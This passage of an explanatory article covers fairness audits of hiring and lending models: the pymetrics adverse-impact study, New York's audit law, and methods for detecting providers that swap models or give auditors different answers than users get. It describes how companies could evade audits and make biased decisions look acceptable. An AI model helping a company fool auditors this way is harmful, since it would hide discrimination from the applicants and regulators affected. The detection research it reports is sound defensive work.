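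An auditor who pools the results for several jobs can miss adverse impact in each of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

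Job 1 has an adverse impact on Black applicants and job 2 has one on White applicants. When the auditor pools the two jobs, the disparities almost cancel, and the combined ratio of 0.95 is well above the limit even though job 1 still disadvantages Black applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that does not exist within any single job. Suppose a model passes 20 per cent of applicants from every group for one job and 80 per cent for another. If 150 of 200 Black applicants apply for the first job and 150 of 200 White applicants apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other job, 70 Black and 130 White applicants pass. The pooled ratio of Black to White pass rates is 0.54, although the rates are equal within each job. An auditor should calculate the ratio for each job before combining them.

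### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block publication. An outsider would need similar cooperation, or the legal power to demand the records, to do such a study.

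Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing information. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and on average 58.2 per cent of applications received one. They treat the others as rejections, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to review them all by hand.

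A pair test would find no racial gap in these models, because they don't take race as an input and the auditor has nothing to change. Any gap has to come from differences in how people play the games, so the auditor needs results from real players whose race is known.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above 0.8. The table gives the researchers' results for each position separately.

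| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 47 of 883 | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 6 of 748 | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 4 of 877 | 0.82% | 1,519 |

In the affected positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group, a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations across 39,986 applications.

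Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26 per cent as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but in the paper that figure is the share of Black applicants' applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.70 per cent.

Chance probably explains few of the 82 flagged positions. The researchers corrected for the number of tests using a method that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 per cent, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136.

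The flagged positions had an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 in the others. This is partly because larger samples make gaps easier to detect, so positions with few Black applicants could have had equally large gaps that the test missed. The researchers also didn't know the race of about 60 per cent of applicants, and left out positions where fewer than 30 had reported it. For these reasons, they expect their counts to be too low. The missing data could also distort the rates in either direction if people who report their race play differently from those who don't.

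Combining positions, even within the same occupation, usually hid the adverse impact. The average ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across eight positions. Combining men and women also hid some of the disparity. When the researchers compared groups defined by both race and sex, 43.84 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them.

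The study can't establish that any employer acted illegally. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't tell whether the models were picking better workers. They also couldn't tell whom the employers finally hired, or whether another procedure would have served the employers equally well with smaller gaps. American rules would not apply to many of the applications, since only about 35 per cent of applicants whose country was recorded were in the United States.

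### Rejected everywhere

Because many employers used the same vendor, the records also show how often the same person was rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If each position had rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

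They then checked data from an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of repeated rejection in that data was close to what independent decisions would produce. This supports their suspicion that sharing a vendor makes rejections more alike, although the two datasets also differ in the types of job and applicant. Their most striking figure is that 4 per cent of people who applied to exactly ten positions were rejected by all of them, but that group had only 522 people, so the figure represents about 20 applicants.

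To find out whether these people had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers combined application records with queries to the models. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through 495 models, which worked for 939 of them. Each of these 939 applicants got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The records alone could not have shown this, because they contain only the applications people made. The same method can't show what would have happened if an applicant had been of another race, because the models don't use race as an input.

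### How an average hid the gaps

Researchers at pymetrics had previously published their own analysis, which found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. It covered about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, and reported an average ratio of 0.93 between the selection rates of Black and White candidates. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this finding to the use of aggregate results.

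To get that average, the company's researchers calculated a ratio for each job rather than pooling the jobs, and gave more weight to jobs with more minority candidates. But a ratio above 1 in one job can still offset a low ratio in another. In the two-job example, the Black selection rate divided by the White one is 0.60 in job 1 and 1.33 in job 2, which average 0.97. Bommasani and colleagues instead compare each group with the most selected group in the same job, so no ratio can exceed 1. The ratios for Black applicants are then 0.60 and 1, which average 0.80. In the pymetrics records, that average was 0.84.

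The standard deviation of the ratios was 0.10, so the limit of 0.8 was only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, the company's figures implied that about one job in ten would fall below the limit. This crude estimate ignores statistical significance, but it is close to the 10.6 per cent of positions that Bommasani and colleagues flagged. A vendor that publishes an average ratio should therefore also publish how many jobs fall below 0.8.

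### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation.

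Cen and Alur write that the city's rules require auditors to calculate selection rates, median scores, scoring rates and impact ratios. The *scoring rate* is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. It lets auditors calculate an impact ratio for a tool that gives scores but makes no decisions. Auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. Auditors can look at other features of the tool, but the law doesn't require it.

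Two groups can have the same scoring rate but pass the employer's own cut-off at different rates. If the eight loan applicants from the first section were applying for jobs, two people in each group would score above the overall median of 0.5, so the impact ratio would be 1. But at a cut-off of 0.7, only people from group A would get an interview.

The rules also limit which data the auditor can use:

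- The audit must normally use *historical data* from real use of the tool, either by the employer or, in some circumstances, by other employers.
- An auditor may use *test data*, such as made-up applications, only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.
- The auditor can't infer anyone's sex, race or ethnicity. People who didn't report it drop out of that part of the analysis.
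- An audit can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the published results disclose this.

The preference for historical data means the results describe real applicants. But it weakens the audit where few people report their race, and the auditor can't fill the gaps by guessing race from names. Test data would let an auditor run controlled comparisons, but it is allowed only as a last resort. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

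The city's guidance creates a larger problem because, when a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, its example calculation appears to merge all of the data. Bommasani and colleagues object that this hides the disparities they found. The merged pymetrics records would give an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, without showing that the test found adverse impact in 82 positions. They recommend that auditors report each position separately.

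Compliance is difficult to check from outside. Bommasani and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found the law had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer can conclude that its software doesn't "substantially" assist a decision and publish nothing. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or doesn't use such a tool. Researchers without access to employers' hiring processes therefore can't calculate a reliable compliance rate by counting published audits.

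To use a tool, an employer must have it audited, publish information about the audit and notify candidates. These conditions don't depend on the impact ratio, so a published audit does not mean that the tool met a standard. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply with this law, although it may then face questions under federal law.

### What a passed audit certifies

In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and other outside researchers audited pymetrics with much more access than a consumer group or a New York auditor is likely to get. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* reports that they received the source code for the company's screening product, completed work from seven client projects, and the full data for one of them. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The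 contract allowed the auditors to publish negative results.

Auditors checked whether pymetrics followed its stated procedure before releasing a model. The procedure was to test each new model on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 people who had already played the company's games, with equal numbers from each racial, ethnic and gender category. A model could be released only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8, both when the top half of scores passed and when only the top 30 per cent did.

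The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models didn't use demographic data as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model through the process by manipulating the training data, but either the tests detected the bias or training removed it. An employee could still have uploaded an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

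A model can pass this test and still have an adverse impact in use, because the people who apply for a job may differ from the reference group. Suppose a model passes 50 per cent of White players and 42 per cent of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.84. If the job attracts White applicants whose playing style suits the model better, their pass rate might be 60 per cent. If the rate for Black applicants stays at 42 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.70.

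Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk. The reference group contained only people who had previously applied through pymetrics and chosen to answer a demographic survey, and the auditors could not fully check whether it represented future applicants. The company told them that it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit didn't cover that process. The audit also left out combinations of race and sex, the games' ability to predict job performance, and versions of the product that pymetrics had customised for particular clients.

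The records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed cover the period before and after this audit. They show that passing the test before release was not enough to prevent adverse impact on real applicants. They don't prove that pymetrics' later checks failed, because they don't show whether the company later replaced the models behind the 82 flagged positions.

Wilson and colleagues certified that the standard product, as it existed in 2020, carried out the fairness test that the company had described. They could establish this only because they had the code, and hiring records could not have confirmed it so directly. But an employer that wants to know whether the software has an adverse impact in its own hiring has to compare selection rates among its own applicants for each job, at the cut-off it uses.

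## Whether the audited answers are the ones users get

If a consumer group sends applications from 1,570 women and 1,570 men to a bank's model, it learns how the model answered those applications. To conclude anything about the bank's customers, it also has to assume that the model would have given them the same answers. Cen and Alur treat query results as faithful to how the model behaves in practice, but this assumption can fail even if nobody intends it to. An auditor can check parts of it, and for some language models the check costs almost nothing.

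### How the answers can differ

Models can change after they are audited. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 language model services from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have a 58 per cent chance of changing within a year of an audit. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 per year at Fireworks. Most of the changes affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

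Faults can also alter a model's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Auditors usually query a model through its programming interface, while most people use an app or website. The consumer product may have a different temperature or add a system prompt, which is standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received answers from a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor using the programming interface at the time would probably have missed the problem. Instructions can also affect fairness. When Karvonen and Marks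 added a company's description to a hiring prompt, gaps of up to 12 points appeared.

Special access for researchers has had similar problems. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which the data or models that companies shared did not match what users experienced. It also cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

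Filters and people can change a decision after the model has made it. Suppose a bank's model accepts 50 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and a loan officer then rejects 10 per cent of the accepted men and 30 per cent of the accepted women. The final acceptance rates are 45 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women, but an auditor who queries only the model finds no gap. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025) avoid this problem in theory by treating the model and the company's business rules as one system, but in practice the auditor needs a way to query that whole system.

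A company could also deliberately give an auditor different answers from those it gives users.

### Repeating queries as an ordinary user

The most direct check is to submit some of the audit's applications again through the channel that customers use. If a share $f$ of the audit answers differ from the ones customers get, $k$ randomly chosen repeats will reveal at least one difference with probability

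$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 2 per cent of the answers differ, an auditor has a 64 per cent chance of noticing with 50 repeats. Small shares matter because, in an audit with 200 people per group, two different answers in one group are enough to move the gap by a percentage point. If a language model's answers vary randomly, two replies can differ by chance, so the auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs.

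This check works less well if the company can recognise the repeated queries. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol makes the repeats more informative by hiding which answers the audit will use. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases, and the company answers them all and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entries someone reads. In the researchers' calculations for credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of detecting altered answers. The chance stayed very small for the hate speech data, where the smallest group made up 8 per cent of the pool.

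Retrieving an entry took about 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The larger obstacle is that the company has to take part, which a regulator may be able to require but a consumer group can't.

### Estimates that remain valid after an update

Repeating queries shows whether the answers match now, but the bank may update its model next month. Yan and Zhang therefore define a stronger kind of estimate, which has to remain accurate for any model the bank might switch to without changing the answers the auditor has already seen. Let $H$ be the set of models the bank might use, $h^*$ its current model, $S$ the inputs the auditor has queried, and $\mu(h)$ the demographic parity gap of model $h$. An estimate $\hat\mu$ is **manipulation-proof** to within $\varepsilon$ if

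$$|\mu(h)-\hat\mu|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } h\in H \text{ with } h(S)=h^*(S)$$

The version space is the set of models that match every answer the auditor has received, and Yan and Zhang's active estimator narrows it with each query. Their manipulation-proof guarantee also covers routine retraining. The auditor can repeat the same queries after an update, and if the answers haven't changed, the old estimate still holds.

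A random sample can give an accurate estimate of the current gap without being manipulation-proof. Suppose group A has 2,000 members, the auditor queries 1,000 of them at random, and the bank accepts 500. The current acceptance rate for the whole group is then close to 50 per cent. If the bank's type of model is flexible enough to give the other 1,000 people any combination of answers, the bank could update its model to accept all or none of them without changing any answer the auditor has seen. The group's acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent.

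Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that clever query selection can't solve this problem for such flexible models. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has not queried. An update could change the answer for every one of these people, so the acceptance rate in group A can vary by $u_A$ and the rate in group B by $u_B$. The difference between the largest and smallest possible gaps is therefore

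$$u_A+u_B$$

If the auditor queries 10 per cent of each group, the possible gaps span 180 percentage points out of a maximum of 200. To narrow that range to 10 points, the auditor would have to query 95 per cent of each group. The formula depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group but not on which ones, so no method of choosing them can do better than random sampling. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the bank uses, because the auditor then can't rule out any pattern of answers.

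Godinot and colleagues also analyse a less flexible model that memorises a fixed number of answers and refuses everyone else. In a population of 1,000, an auditor with 100 queries gained nothing from choosing them well once the model could memorise more than about 700 answers.

They then tested four common types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, on student, criminal justice and census data. The range of possible gaps was close to zero for linear models on the two larger datasets, but close to the maximum for the most flexible trees on the census data. The versions that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit. But choosing the version that was hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, so wanting an accurate model doesn't by itself lead a company to choose one that is easy to audit.

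Despite the results in *Under manipulations*, an auditor can still measure the current gap by random sampling. A sample of 1,000 people from each group gives a margin of error of about 4 points. For a very flexible model, however, the auditor can't extend that measurement to future versions. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies updates that leave the audited gap unchanged. Its condition for auditing them uses the statistical parity dimension, a complexity measure weaker than the VC dimension.

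### Checking answers against private labels

An auditor may know the right answers to some of its queries even if it knows nothing about the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use this knowledge to check whether the answers could plausibly come from the model users get. The auditor sends a set of labelled cases, measures the demographic parity gap, and counts the wrong answers. If the error rate is above a threshold $\tau$, the auditor concludes that the answers came from a different model.

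The method relies on three assumptions. The company's real model must have an error rate below $\tau$, so that the auditor never accuses an honest company. Some fair model must also have an error rate below $\tau$, because otherwise the auditor would know before the audit that the company was unfair. Finally, the labels must be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest, so using public benchmark data can't prevent this manipulation.

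How well the check works depends on $\delta$, the distance between the right answers and the nearest set of answers with no gap. If the right answers already have no gap, $\delta$ is zero and the check detects nothing, because the audited answers can then be perfectly fair and perfectly accurate whatever users receive. If $\delta$ equals $\tau$, detection is certain. Between these extremes, the probability of detection depends on the ratio of $\delta$ to $\tau$ and on the number of queries. The calculation treats every model within the threshold as equally likely, which is convenient but probably unrealistic.

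The researchers tested the method on models that predict employment from census data and on networks that recognise features such as a smile in celebrity photographs. The gap in the audit answers could differ by 10 to 20 percentage points from the gap users experienced. For each task, they then set $\tau$ to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. The largest difference that could escape detection fell to zero only for recognising smiles.

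Smiles are easy to recognise, so an unmanipulated model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict error threshold. On harder tasks, the threshold has to allow for more genuine mistakes, so some answers altered for the audit can go undetected. Suppose an auditor has 500 labelled cases from each group, the real model gets 15 per cent of them wrong, and the threshold is 20 per cent. Another 50 wrong answers would not exceed the threshold, but if they were all refusals in one group, they would change the gap between the groups by 10 percentage points.

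Lending is a difficult case for this method because the right answers are missing for people whom every lender refused.

### Pooling counts from many auditors

Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups may each have realistic cases that they can't share for privacy reasons. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose AUDITOPUS, which lets such organizations audit a model together by sharing only counts. Each auditor reports how many people from each group it has submitted and how many of them received a positive decision. Adding up the counts before calculating the gap between groups gives the same result as one auditor submitting all the cases. That result describes the combined population, so it can hide a gap at one hospital, just as pooled hiring records can hide a gap in one job.

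The danger is that some auditors may report false counts to make the model look fair. Comparing auditors with one another doesn't reliably reveal this, because honest auditors can have very different cases. AUDITOPUS therefore compares each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. If earlier reports suggest a positive rate of $p$ for a group, and a new batch has $s$ positive decisions among $m$ people, the difference in standard deviations is

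$$z=\frac{s-mp}{\sqrt{mp(1-p)}}$$

AUDITOPUS calculates $z$ for the positive rate in each group and for the share of cases from group A. It takes the largest absolute value, $Z$, caps it at 8, and gives the batch a weight of $1/(1+Z)^2$. Suppose an auditor's past reports show a positive rate of 30 per cent for women, and its next batch includes 150 women. If 48 receive a positive decision, $z$ is 0.53 and the weight is 0.42, provided the other two values are no larger. If 60 receive one, $z$ is 2.67 and the weight is at most 0.07.

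Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, using a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The table shows how often the audit wrongly declared the model fair, with a tolerated gap of 5 percentage points.

| True gap | Without protection | With AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|
| 27.2 points | 95% | 0% |
| 14.8 points | 97% | 0% |
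| 6.3 points | 100% | 9% |

On average, AUDITOPUS reduced the error in the estimated gap by 78 per cent, from 15.8 points to 3.4. Its protection was weakest for the nearly fair model because an error of 1.3 points was enough to bring the estimate within the tolerance. With 19 dishonest auditors, the audit wrongly passed this model in 20 per cent of runs. A regulator could reduce the problem by reporting the estimated gap and its uncertainty instead of only a verdict.

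These results assume that dishonest auditors don't work together and that the honest auditors' cases represent the people the model serves. The weights measure consistency rather than accuracy, so an auditor that misclassifies people the same way every time keeps its influence. Most importantly, Biswas and colleagues assume that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary traffic and answers both alike. AUDITOPUS protects the audit from false reports by auditors, but it doesn't check whether users get the same answers as auditors.

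### Testing whether the model has changed

An auditor can test whether a service still runs the same language model without repeating the whole fairness audit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies from the service with replies from a reference, which can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Like the energy distance that Rauba and colleagues use, the test compares the two sets of replies while allowing for the variation within each. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as watermarking and storing the weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 differed from the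 weights Meta had released.

Two later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. An auditor with score access can send the letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log-probabilities from two periods. Chauvin and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find the 37 suspected changes. The method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log-probabilities it needs.

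The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only label access. It looks for short prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the reply. At a temperature of 0, tiny variations in the service's computations make its replies switch between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time. Getting the same first token in three replies to one prompt isn't enough to show a change, because two evenly matched tokens would produce that result with probability $2\times(1/2)^3$, or 25 per cent. The researchers therefore use five prompts, which reduces the probability of seeing that result on every prompt by chance to about 0.1 per cent.

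| Test | Access needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Label-only | Less than \$1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Score | \$0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Label-only | \$2.20 a year for hourly checks |

B3IT found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of them can be confirmed in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. A fairness audit of the first model would have given users no information about its replacement.

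The tests can also be wrong or impossible to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting that the researchers had stored a smaller model's weights less precisely, and that different serving software could make the same model look different. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with an authentic copy on the auditor's own computers, which isn't possible for a closed model. B3IT failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token.

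A detected change means the old results may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less fair, or even whether the provider changed the model or the computers it runs on. An auditor could therefore run one of these tests every day and repeat the full fairness audit only after an alarm. If there is no alarm, the auditor has some evidence that the programming interface is stable, but not that the consumer app gives the same answers.

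### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

A company can also prove something about its model while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties the company to one set of weights. It then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the auditor that a calculation with those weights gave a particular result and reveals nothing else about them. For example, the proof could show that the committed model has a demographic parity gap below 5 points on an agreed dataset.

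Godinot and colleagues (2026) describe several systems of this kind. One proves that a company followed a fair training procedure for a decision tree, and another lets outsiders verify an audit without seeing the model or the data. A third certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use, which comes closest to what an auditor of a deployed model needs. These systems offer strong guarantees but typically need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing.

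Proofs require especially heavy computation for language models. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that zkLLM takes several minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. If proving each answer took five minutes, the 3,140 answers in the consumer group's audit would need about 11 days of continuous computing. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation to show which model produced an answer, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

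The bank could prove that a committed model is fair and then use a different model for its customers. To rule this out, it would also have to prove, for each customer's application, that the committed model produced the answer. That proof still wouldn't show whether a loan officer later overruled the model.

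## What access beyond outputs and scores adds

An auditor with access only to outputs and scores may establish that a hiring model rejects more women than men, and that users get the same answers the auditor did, without learning why the gap exists or how the employer could close it. The auditor's queries may also miss rarer cases of unequal treatment. Weights, activations, training data and internal documents can help with all of these problems. Researchers disagree about how much of this material auditors should get, though less than the titles of their papers suggest.

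### The case that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues note that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Queries can expose a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that there are none. For example, a model might treat men and women alike on every CV the auditor sends but differently on CVs that mention both a career break and a foreign degree.

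An auditor who can look inside a model may be able to draw conclusions about many inputs at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a language model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of replies that showed none. A fairness auditor could similarly test whether a hiring model's activations reveal an applicant's sex. It would be reassuring if the classifier could not predict sex, although it may have been too simple to detect the information. A successful prediction would show much less, because the model may represent an applicant's sex only to interpret the pronouns in a reference letter.

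Queries also test a system as a whole. Suppose an employer's software discards CVs with long gaps in employment before its model reads the rest. The filter removes 20 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and the model accepts half of those who remain in each group. An auditor who sends whole applications would measure acceptance rates of 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. The filter causes all of this 10-point difference, so the employer could retrain the model without reducing it.

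Casper and colleagues also argue that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or a regulator to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. They fear that query-only audits will become the norm simply because such audits came first. As of early 2024, the outside audits of leading models they knew of had involved only queries and limited documentation. Companies had lobbied to keep auditors' access limited. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

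### The case for queries as a guaranteed minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its components connect, without the weights) and the trained model. The first three can all look fine while the model behaves badly. Two banks could train on the same loan records with different settings and get models that are equally accurate but have different gaps between men and women. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the decisions applicants will face, so Cen and Alur want every auditor to be able to query it. They compare querying to crash-testing a car; access to the weights would be like inspecting every part.

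Queries have practical advantages too. If a bank replaces a decision tree with a neural network, a consumer group can send the same applications again without designing a new test. It can also test applications the bank hasn't yet received, even before the bank releases the model. The bank doesn't have to hand over its code or its customers' data. Testing a human hiring department this way would mean gathering everyone involved and asking them to assess the same applications, and they could hide their real preferences.

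Cen and Alur don't claim that queries are always enough. Queries can't reveal what a developer intended, which matters in much of American law, or whether the developer followed good practice. In about 2017, one of Facebook's objectives for ranking its News Feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. An auditor who had seen the training procedure could have questioned that weighting much earlier.

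### Where they differ

Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues' paper and agree that access to internals can reveal more about how to fix a problem. Casper and colleagues call access to internals and documents necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient. The two groups disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add further access when the claim under test requires it. For a rule about selection rates, such as New York City's hiring law, they doubt that an auditor needs more than queries and a suitable set of applicants. Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access whenever a system needs more scrutiny. They think safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low, whereas Cen and Alur consider confidentiality a reason to keep access narrow.

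Some of this comes from considering different failures. Casper and colleagues write largely about general-purpose models, where a single strange prompt might elicit dangerous help. A demographic parity gap is a difference between group averages, so rare failures hardly affect it. If a bank's model wrongly refuses one woman in 10,000 because of her sex, the gap changes by 0.01 percentage points.

Cen and Alur have the better argument about measuring a gap. It is less clear who is right about guaranteeing that sex never affects a decision. MAFT found about as many discriminatory pairs with estimated gradients as other methods did with real ones, so access to real gradients alone adds little except speed. But the methods that could map all the discriminatory inputs of a tree-based model, or prove that a network had none, needed the model's internals. This supports Casper and colleagues on guarantees,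 where queries are weakest, at least for models small enough to analyse.

### Removing a hiring bias from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks provide the most direct evidence of what access to a language model's internals adds. When they added a company's description to the hiring prompt, instructions not to discriminate no longer prevented gaps by race and gender. They tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gap in interview rates reached 15 percentage points with some combinations of model, company and instruction.

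They then changed the activations of four open models, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The method assumes that a model represents race or gender roughly as a direction in its activations, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on synthetic texts about people of different races or genders, and record the activations at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average activations from the other's, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$.
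3. Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and call the midpoint $b$.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. If one group's average lies at 3 and the other's at 1, then $b=2$. An activation at 2.7 decreases by 0.7 and one at 1.2 increases by 0.8, so both end up at 2 and the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. Karvonen and Marks applied the change for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

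They tested the edited models on 111 real CVs from information technology workers. With Meta's description in the prompt, Mistral Small had favoured Black applicants by 11 points. After the edit, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 across all the models and prompts. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, Mistral Small lost only 0.1 points, but the smaller Gemma-3 model fell from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent. Using the midpoint was important because setting the position along $u$ to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

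This is a weaker argument for giving auditors the weights than it first looks. Karvonen and Marks compared answers both to find the bias and to check that the edit had worked. An outside auditor could do both with label-only access, while the developer, who already has the weights, made the repair. Karvonen and Marks also found similar gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they couldn't try the edit on those models because they had no access to the activations.

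Internals did help explain why a gap exists, which matters to auditors. In another experiment, the CVs had no names, but each listed membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A pair test can't show whether they were responding to race, because the colleges may also differ in prestige. But editing out the race direction, which the researchers had obtained from separate texts, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, but doesn't prove it, because names can also signal social class, and the direction may have captured some of that too.

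The tests covered only Black and White applicants, and only men and women. They also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally include.

### Explanations that hide unequal treatment

Many tools try to explain a model from its outputs alone. Casper and colleagues warn that such explanations often fail to identify which features caused a decision, and that a company can exploit them to make harmful decisions look acceptable.

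A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average score changes with one feature. To draw the point for age $a$, the auditor sets everyone's age to $a$, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the scores:

$$\text{PD}(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(a,\,r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is everything in record $i$ except age. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are 20 and have been in their jobs for one year, and the other half are 60 and have been in theirs for 30 years. The model gives these scores:

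| | One year in the job | 30 years in the job |
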